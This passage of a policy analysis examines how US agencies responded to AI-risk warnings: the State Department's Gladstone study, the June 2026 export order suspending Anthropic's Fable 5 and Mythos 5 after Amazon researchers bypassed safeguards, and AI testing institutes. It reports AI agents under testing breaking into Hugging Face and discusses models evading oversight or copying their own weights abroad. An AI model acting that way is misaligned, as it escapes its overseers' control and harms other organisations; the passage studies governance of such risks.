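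The bureau's programme money had similar limits. The AI study was paid for by the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which the bureau describes as especially suited to "unanticipated or unusually difficult circumstances". The fund's authority comes from section 504 of the FREEDOM Support Act of 1992, according to the State Department's 2026 call for proposals, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. Congress passed that law after the collapse of the Soviet Union, mainly to help the countries that emerged from it. Using the law to fund AI research raises few of the legal difficulties an agency would face if it extended an equally old statute to cover licensing AI models, because a study doesn't require anyone to do anything and so gives companies little reason to sue.

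Other parts of the bureau's budget came with stricter conditions. In a call for nuclear security projects for fiscal year 2023, the State Department said the programme was meant to build capacity abroad and did not fund security improvements at American institutions. The bureau faced a similar limit with AI. *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024), which the State Department posted on 1 April, three weeks after Gladstone's report became public, offered $2 million to protect AI systems from theft and leaks. American experts could attend the workshops, but the department required the winner to test the new security measures at a developer outside the United States.

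Gladstone was worried about weak security at leading American companies. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times about researchers who took their laptops to Starbucks to work on AI. His brother passed on a story about a laboratory's security official who believed China had not stolen the lab's work, since no model of similar quality had appeared there. The Harrises pointed out that a thief would have good reason to hide what he had taken. The bureau evidently took the risk of theft seriously, but it could not pay to improve security at these companies, only elsewhere.

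The bureau's interagency role was more useful. During the study, Gladstone held workshops where specialists in weapons of mass destruction from across the government looked for flaws in its analysis and recommendations. Harris called these workshops unprecedented. A four-person company would normally have trouble gathering such people, so the department's sponsorship probably helped. The bureau could bring AI to other agencies' attention this way, but it could not make them act.

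Even inside the State Department, the bureau's position was weak. Schwartz and Wier (2025), drawing on their experience as deputy assistant secretaries there, write in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* that the department puts the interests of its regional and country offices ahead of subjects such as nonproliferation. Presidents of both parties had often given important negotiations to special envoys who bypassed the arms control officials and sometimes ignored their advice. In 2024, the under secretary in charge of the bureau had the smallest staff of any comparable office, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger.

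Schwartz and Wier also cite the Biden administration's decision, in its last days, to remove three Indian nuclear organizations from an export control list. They think the decision damaged nonproliferation standards and that a stronger under secretary might have prevented it. If the department's arms control officials could be overruled on nuclear exports, which they had handled for decades, they were unlikely to get their way on regulating AI.

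### What Gladstone recommended

Gladstone delivered its 247-page report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later. The executive summary describes thirteen months of work. Gladstone consulted more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials and staff at cloud computing companies. A disclaimer on the first page states that the report's views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. Such disclaimers are routine on commissioned work, so this one isn't evidence that the department disagreed, but it meant the department could use the report without having to defend it.

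Harris and colleagues proposed starting with measures that the executive branch could take within one to three years. An "AI Observatory" would keep the government's knowledge of the field up to date, and an interagency task force would oversee temporary safety rules for developers. The government would also tighten controls on the supply of AI chips. Meanwhile, it would train officials, agree on the warning signs of an AI incident, plan for various scenarios, and fund safety research.

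Later, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and issue licences. Congress would also set civil and criminal liability for harm caused by AI and define emergency powers for incidents that move too fast for normal procedures. Finally, the United States would seek to put the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to check that countries comply.

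The licensing system would depend on the computing power used to train a model. Above one threshold, training would be illegal. Above a second, lower threshold, a company would need permission to train a model and to release it. The new agency would set both thresholds, but as an example the report suggested placing the ban just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which were among the leading models at the time. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. Harris and colleagues also wanted the government to consider outlawing, possibly with prison sentences for violators, the publication of powerful models' "weights", the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

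To decide how strict the rules should be, they used a measure similar to "breakout time" in nuclear policy, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, they defined it as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that matched the best in existence. If the training takes C calculations and the actor's chips can perform h calculations a month, the breakout time is roughly C/h months. Their example rules would keep it at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, even under the worst assumptions.

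Suppose such a model takes 18 million units of computing to train. To guarantee that training takes an unlicensed actor at least 18 months, regulators would have to limit that actor to chips that provide no more than 1 million units a month. If researchers then found a way to train the same model with 9 million units, the same chips could do it in nine months, and regulators would have to halve the limit. Better algorithms weaken any control based on chips, and the report acknowledged that they could eventually make such controls impractical. It suggested that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research on more efficient training, but conceded that this might be unworkable and might harm the American industry.

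The title *Defense in Depth* refers to using several overlapping protections, so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. This works best if the protections fail for different reasons. But the training ban, the licensing thresholds and the chip controls all assume that dangerous models need a great deal of computing power, so all three would be weaker if such models could be trained with much less. Liability, contingency plans and safety research depend much less on that assumption.

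Harris and colleagues acknowledged that some of their recommendations might be flawed and asked for specialists to check them. They also acknowledged the difficulty that excessive regulation could damage innovation. They wanted a wide margin of safety because the harm from AI might be irreversible. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than they do could accept their reasoning and still find the margin far too wide.

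The plan was also a poor match for the office that had paid for it. The bureau needed to know whether to add AI to the risks it monitored, but it received a programme for the whole executive branch, Congress and other countries. Only the international part would have fallen mainly to the State Department. Gladstone may have been right that the danger required all of this, but even if the bureau had agreed with nearly every recommendation, it would have had the power to carry out few of them.

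### What became of the recommendations

Greg Allen, the analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban, but he told TIME that it might change its approach after "some kind of exogenous shock". He also doubted that a ban on publishing large models would work, because American law has limited reach and developers of open models might move to Europe.

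In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This was arguably such a shock, and it led to bills and briefings, but no limit on training had followed by early December. Allen's prediction has held so far, but it is hard to refute because he could always say that the shock was too small.

Some of Gladstone's milder ideas did better. Several security measures in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which applies mainly to government agencies and not to companies, resemble what Gladstone had proposed the year before. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a response from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed those measures.

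| Gladstone's recommendation | Closest later step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban training above a computing threshold | Sanders and Casar's bill to pause advanced AI development | Not passed |
| Create an agency to license frontier models | A White House framework advised Congress against new AI regulators | The White House opposes it |
| Define emergency powers | Lieu and Moran's bill on shutting down AI systems | Not passed |
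| Tie chip exports to technology that monitors how buyers use the chips | The Action Plan called for exploring ways to verify where chips are | Partly taken up |
| Plan for AI incidents | The Action Plan called for planning and for sharing information about vulnerabilities | Taken up as policy |
| Monitor frontier AI through an observatory | The Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks | Taken up in another form |

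The first three recommendations needed new laws, and Congress has passed none of them. The executive branch could begin on the last three alone, with little burden on AI developers. The results may therefore reflect how hard it is to pass a law more than which of Gladstone's ideas officials found convincing.

It is also doubtful that the steps in the table came from Gladstone's report, because many groups were proposing similar ones. A researcher at IAPS, for instance, said that in 2024 he and a colleague had written the first full report on verifying the location of AI chips, and that the institute had championed the idea. Planning for incidents is an obvious precaution that officials might have thought of on their own. The similarity alone is weak evidence of Gladstone's influence. Establishing that influence would require drafts of the Action Plan, or testimony from those who wrote it,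 showing that they had used the report.

### The bureau's own work on AI after the report

The bureau's later calls for proposals are better evidence of what it learned from the warning. In late 2024, the State Department's first *Mitigating Proliferation Risks* call offered $4 million for work on AI models that design molecules, twice the earlier $2 million for security at AI developers. Scientists had shown that models built to find new medicines could also identify chemicals about as potent as nerve agents. The bureau wanted researchers to look for weaknesses in these models, test safeguards and persuade foreign laboratories and companies to adopt them.

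By then AI was part of the bureau's regular work. The State Department's threat-reduction programme for fiscal year 2025 aimed to keep hostile states and groups from obtaining, among other things, emerging technologies that could help with weapons of mass destruction. The amount it offered for AI had risen from $250,000 to $4 million in two years, though the department warned applicants that funding was not guaranteed.

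Both later calls concerned people who might steal or misuse AI. Neither sought ways to keep an AI system under its developer's control, although the bureau's 2022 call had asked about misalignment and loss of control was half of Gladstone's warning. The bureau seems to have kept the part of the warning that resembled its existing work. It had spent decades preventing hostile states and terrorists from obtaining nerve agents, and a model that designs nerve agents gives them a new way to do so. Loss of control does not fit that pattern, because it need not involve a hostile state or terrorist.

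This was a sensible use of the bureau's expertise. Its staff knew about chemical weapons and had foreign partners to work with, but they had no special knowledge of alignment research and no access to American companies' models. Any action on the other half of the warning, however, had to come from another office, and the bureau could not assign the work to one.

The bureau's successor repeated the $4 million call in 2026, with a July deadline. This might mean that the first competition produced too few good projects, or that the department wanted more of the same work. The department dropped a requirement to build on AI principles from the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and asked instead for results that would protect national security. It also asked for safeguards that would still work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Gladstone, by contrast,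 had wanted the government to consider making it a crime to publish the most powerful of these models.

### An institution that kept changing

The bureau inherited its mandate from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Kennedy administration set up in 1961 as an independent body. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) describes the later changes. In 1999 the Clinton administration folded the agency into the State Department and created an under secretary position to supervise its work. The Bush administration formed the nonproliferation bureau in 2005 by merging two existing bureaus. In 2010 the Obama administration moved some of its offices into another bureau for arms control and verification.

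Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged those two bureaus into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation in July 2025. The merger was part of a plan to reduce the department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and cut its US-based staff by 15 percent. The bureau that had commissioned the AI study ceased to exist less than a year and a half after receiving it.

Kimball reported that current and former officials expected the merger to leave the government less able to deal with weapons proliferation. One assistant secretary would replace two, the under secretary would have more subjects to supervise, and job cuts could drive out specialists. Schwartz and Wier defended the merger. They pointed out that both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for international nuclear negotiations, and that officials had trouble explaining the division to outsiders. They also thought a larger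 organization would have more influence within the department. But they shared the concern about staff and money, which they expected to matter much more than the number of bureaus.

DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that the old bureaus had often been at odds and that the new one was working well. He listed its achievements, including a completed agreement on civil nuclear cooperation and talks on several more. These achievements are reasonable signs that the new bureau could still do its traditional work, but they were reported by the official in charge, and they are little evidence of whether it kept the people who understood AI.

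Rubio's plan also included a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which built on the work of a special envoy whom the Biden administration had appointed to coordinate the department's policy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* describes the bureau's formal launch in March 2026 under Anny Vu, a diplomat who had recently run the American embassy in China. Its five offices handle cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Computer Weekly noted that the bureau reports to DiNanno, so he supervises both the new bureau and the successor to the old one.

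The department notified Congress on the same day the White House published its framework for AI legislation, which advised against new AI regulators. The two decisions are compatible because the new bureau does not regulate anyone. DiNanno described its tools as diplomacy and help from other agencies. Its job on AI is to promote American AI security as an international standard and to "impose costs" on adversaries who misuse AI systems.

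The State Department now has at least one obvious bureau to receive Gladstone's warning about weapons. The Bureau of Emerging Threats leads on AI-related threats to national security, and the merged bureau still handles AI models for chemistry and biology. Either could receive a warning about an AI-designed pathogen, and they might disagree about who should answer it, but DiNanno could settle that.

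It is much less clear where a warning about loss of control would fit. DiNanno told the senators that the new bureau's remit was "unbounded in terms of domain", but almost every task he described involved an adversary, and officials told ABC News that the bureau would concentrate on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. In the Hugging Face break-in four months later, the agents belonged to an American company that was testing them, and they attacked another company. DiNanno's description did not rule out studying such an incident, but the bureau would have had no foreign government to negotiate with or punish.

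A law could make the new arrangement more permanent. Without one, a later secretary of state could eliminate the Bureau of Emerging Threats in a reorganization, as others did with its predecessors. In September 2025 Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced *H.R. 5247* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the secretary to maintain both bureaus, and it names engineered biological weapons, lethal autonomous systems and "emerging uses of artificial intelligence" among the subjects of the Bureau of Emerging Threats. But the bureau would perform only the functions the under secretary chose to prescribe, so officials could still ignore AI. The bill also authorizes "the funds necessary" without giving a figure.

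### How much the mandate explains

Public documents confirm that the bureau requested a study of advanced AI in October 2022 and that Gladstone wrote it for $250,000. The Harris brothers are the only source for the earlier part of their story, in which officials agreed with them and sent them elsewhere. They have not named these officials or departments, and Gladstone, which sells briefings on AI, benefits from a story in which it was right before anyone else would listen.

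Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, has supported part of it. He said that Gladstone AI had helped prepare the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT, and the company published the statement in its own press release. His statement is fair evidence that senior people heard the briefings, but Bunnell did not describe how they replied or what they did next.

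If the account is accurate, the bureau's mandate is only one possible reason it acted and the others did not. The bureau also had a flexible fund, at least one team that already took large AI models seriously, and most of a year of contact with Gladstone. Any of these might have been essential. Homeland Security also has duties concerning weapons of mass destruction, so a related mandate was probably not enough by itself to make an office commission such a study. A better test would compare offices with similar mandates, some with flexible money and some without, but too few offices have faced this choice to make that comparison possible.

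The study was also so cheap that the bureau needed little reason to order it. The award is therefore weak evidence of how a mandate would affect an expensive decision. The bureau could not make such a decision about American AI companies because it had no power over them.

It is not known whether the department decided to add AI to the bureau's list. Its June 2024 statement described continuing work but did not mention a decision. Officials may never have made one, or they may have made one without announcing it. The calls for work on molecular models would fit a decision to add AI where it could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but they would also fit individual staff continuing to fund projects that interested them.

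DiNanno's testimony makes it less likely that the study had a lasting effect on the department. He told the senators that the State Department had previously failed to anticipate or respond to how adversaries could turn new technology into weapons, and that the Bureau of Emerging Threats existed to close this gap. A new leader has an interest in criticizing his predecessors. Still, the department had ordered two studies of AI in one month of 2022, and two years later it was offering millions of dollars for safeguards. He either did not know about this work or did not think it counted as a response.

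The bureau could have made it easier to tell by naming, when it commissioned the study, the official who would decide whether to add AI to the list, setting a date for the decision and promising to publish the result. None of this would have required a new law or cost much money. The official would have had to announce a decision even if it was no, and the Harrises would have known whether to look for another office.

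## An existing legal power used within a day: the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The State Department's nonproliferation bureau could pay for a study of dangerous AI, but it had no power to make an American company withdraw a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to forcing such a withdrawal with export law. Amazon's chief executive told senior officials on a Thursday about a weakness in one of Anthropic's new models, and by 10 p.m. on Friday Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer.

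### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

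Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

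Jassy may not have been the only executive to raise concerns, and he may have been responding to a government request. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026), a Reuters story, describes him as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

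On Friday officials told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. These accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since a company that thought the weakness was minor might well refuse to withdraw its newest product at 90 minutes' notice.

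The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

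Lutnick's order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not forbid Americans to use the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The decision was less sudden than this sequence suggests. Officials had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which draws on the same report, suggests that the directive may already have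 been prepared. If so, Jassy gave officials a reason to impose export controls that some of them already wanted.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

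He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards to block the technique Amazon had found. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these promises was a condition in the original letter, where the only instructions to Anthropic were on how to apply for a licence.

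### The letter and the law behind it

American export controls on civilian technology are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what companies may send abroad and when they need a licence. BIS usually has to publish a new rule before it can impose a new requirement on everyone. The department can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence, effective immediately.

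BIS has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters typically concern particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and that public rules often follow. Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners, anywhere in the world.

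He cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order easily. The first concerns a limited set of countries, so it does not clearly cover, for example, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on that concern. The second provision concerns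 kinds of technology, so it better matches a worldwide order, but it may require a slower procedure. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood the statute to require. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access.

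Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their agreement to send an "is informed" letter. The State Department, which had studied the dangers of advanced AI since 2022, therefore had no guaranteed say in the government's strongest action on the subject. Kessler's statement covers the procedure for sending the letter, but it doesn't clearly settle whether the second provision carried a separate duty to consult.

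Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Just over a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, a short time for a new evaluation. But officials could already have known a good deal about the model, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

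### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order depends on treating access to a model as an export or a release. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model runs on a computer elsewhere and only its answer reaches Toronto. Export law was written for things that leave the country, such as machines, software and technical plans. It also covers "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

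*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control. The government's choice among them determines whom the order could cover and how well it would survive in court.

| What the government controls | Whom this would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mostly Anthropic's foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
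| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Lutnick's letter named whole models and no particular kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

The history in the last row is awkward for the department. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought BIS already had the power.

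Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further obstacles in the regulations. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing. The definition of a deemed export also excludes "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model does transfer something valuable. But the same could be said of object code, which the regulations exempt.

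Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote before Lutnick's letter became public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to decide what "release" means without deferring to BIS.

No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to vacate the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. Anthropic chose to negotiate and got its models back in 18 days. Other companies might also prefer a quick settlement to a lawsuit, so a legally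 doubtful power over AI models could remain in use for years without a court examining it.

### Prompt action or a blunt instrument

The government's defenders could point out that officials heard of a security risk from a credible source and dealt with it before anyone was known to have been harmed. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Semafor that the department had protected the country's security "in just two weeks". Chris McGuire, who worked on AI at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that officials had correctly recognized that models this powerful need regulation, but were acting in a reactive and chaotic way.

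Anthropic disputed the evidence from the first evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including a Chinese one and several of its own weaker ones, could also do the most serious thing that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the comparison. Lutnick and Sacks offered no comparable evidence in public.

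Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, testers in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards he had found inadequate.

Anthropic and the officials were partly assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had let through, which was apparently available elsewhere. Officials seem to have looked at the model behind the safeguards, and one told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level of capability. On that view, even a small gap in the safeguards is worrying three days after release, because the next person to look may find a larger one. Neither side could have known within a day whether this would happen.

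Acting quickly is easier to defend when the measure can be undone. Suppose an attack would cause 1,000 units of harm, a permanent ban on the model would cause 100, and a pause to check and repair the weakness would cause 5. The ban is justified only if it prevents an attack that has at least a 10 percent chance of happening. The pause is justified if that chance is at least 0.5 percent. But the government would need a stricter test to act this way regularly. Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that probably no company could make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable. If researchers found ten narrow weaknesses a year in a model and each led to an 18-day shutdown, customers would be without it for about half the year.

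Much of the harm fell on allies. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. McGuire complained that the order denied Canadians the model while loopholes still let China obtain the chips used to make such models. He recalled that Biden administration officials had generally exempted new technologies from the deemed-export rule because they worried about the effect on American business.

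The secrecy was a separate problem. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for everyone. Without a published reason, other developers could not tell what they had to avoid. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might become less open with the government about their models. That would seriously limit what officials know about AI risk, because they depend on those companies for much of their information.

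Some critics suspected that the export order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned a different department and a different decision. Lutnick's willingness to lift the order within three weeks is some evidence that he wanted the weakness fixed.

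### Why this warning moved so fast

Earlier AI warnings had often stalled because nobody was responsible for acting on them or nobody had the legal power to act. This warning faced neither obstacle. Bessent was already responsible for the response to Mythos, so nobody referred Jassy to another department. BIS had a procedure that required no new rule, vote or agreement from other agencies. The order also took almost no government capacity to carry out, because Anthropic had to switch off the models itself.

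The source of the warning also helped. Sacks described it as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Jassy was drawing attention to a problem that could hurt his own company. He could also point to something his researchers had already done with a product on sale to the public, whereas the Harris brothers had been warning about systems that did not yet exist.

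An existing power and a respected messenger are not always enough to make an agency act. In October 2025 the chairmen of four congressional committees wrote to BIS about risks in chipmaking equipment, undersea cables and other sectors, and asked it to use its existing powers over foreign communications technology. At the July hearing Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why it still had not done so. The chairmen had at least as much standing as Jassy, but perhaps they lacked a cabinet secretary who was already worried and a product that had gone on sale that week. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may also have made officials more willing to act on its models, and one case is not enough to separate these influences.

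The legal power officials used also limited what they could order. Jassy had reported a fault in a model's safeguards, but export law deals with foreigners and has no provision for requiring better safeguards. Anthropic could have let an American criminal who knew the technique keep using Fable 5 without breaching the order. This didn't happen only because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. It may be able to next time, since the law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' nationality. A company with that information could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners and leaving the weakness in place for everyone else.

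Officials eventually got better safeguards by bargaining. Lutnick could keep a valuable product off the market until he was satisfied, so Anthropic had a strong reason to offer concessions he had no clear authority to demand.

### The request to OpenAI

The administration apparently did not need to send OpenAI a letter. In late June, news organizations reported that it had asked the company to stagger the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the same day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider availability and said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

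President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and OpenAI may have been willing to cooperate in any case. But it had also just seen a rival lose its best products overnight. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies are less free to refuse a request from an official who has recently used such a tool.

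The GPT-5.6 request also suggests that officials had noted Jassy's comment to Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. But officials dealt with each company separately and published no standard, so a developer planning its next release still had to guess what would trigger a request or an order.

### Whether loss of control fits any such power

Lutnick could act against Fable 5 because foreigners were using it, but a loss of control need not involve a foreign user or government, or anything that crosses a border. Suppose a safety researcher had told Bessent that an American company's unreleased model was evading oversight in the laboratory. Lutnick could perhaps have required a licence before foreign employees worked on the model, but the company's American staff could have kept training it. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting foreign employees might bar some of the researchers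 needed to fix the problem, and losing them would be at least as harmful in this case.

The July break-in at Hugging Face involved no foreign customer whose access officials could have cut off beforehand. An AI system copying its own weights to a server abroad would look more like an export, but a licence requirement works by making people ask permission before they send something, and nobody would have decided to send the weights.

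Other old powers have a similar limit. *Harvard Law Review* considered whether the administration could have used economic sanctions or emergency rules on communications technology instead of export controls. Sanctions law covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the communications rules are meant to deal with foreign adversaries, so a warning about loss of control would give officials little basis for using either.

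Officials could still try to use export controls as leverage, by threatening to block a company's foreign sales until it paused a dangerous training run, just as Lutnick kept Fable 5 offline until Anthropic made changes. This might work on a company that earned a lot of money abroad, but it would do little to one with nothing yet to sell. A court would also be even more sceptical if the government's real concern had nothing to do with exports.

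Shortly before the order, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government be able to block the deployment of a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. This more direct power would let officials consider loss of control openly, without having to base their decision on foreign access to the model. But it would apply when a company was ready to deploy a model, which would have been too late for the agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing.

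## Bodies that test or coordinate without power to compel

The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 because it already administered export controls. Most of the bodies that governments have created for frontier AI since 2023 have no comparable power. Some test models, and others coordinate the many departments that deal with AI. Companies work with these bodies by agreement, so when a warning reaches one, someone else still has to act on it.

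### Two testing institutes

Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The same week, the US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known mainly for voluntary technical standards.

Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June. In September 2026 President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*), but its work stayed much the same.

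Neither the British nor the American institute can require developers to provide a model. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The two institutes have also tested a model together before its release.

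How much the testers learn depends on the access a developer gives them. With an ordinary account, they see only what the safeguards let through, but if the developer switches the safeguards off, they can see what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. The developer gets a free inspection by specialists, some of whom know classified information about weapons or hacking, and still decides when to release the model.

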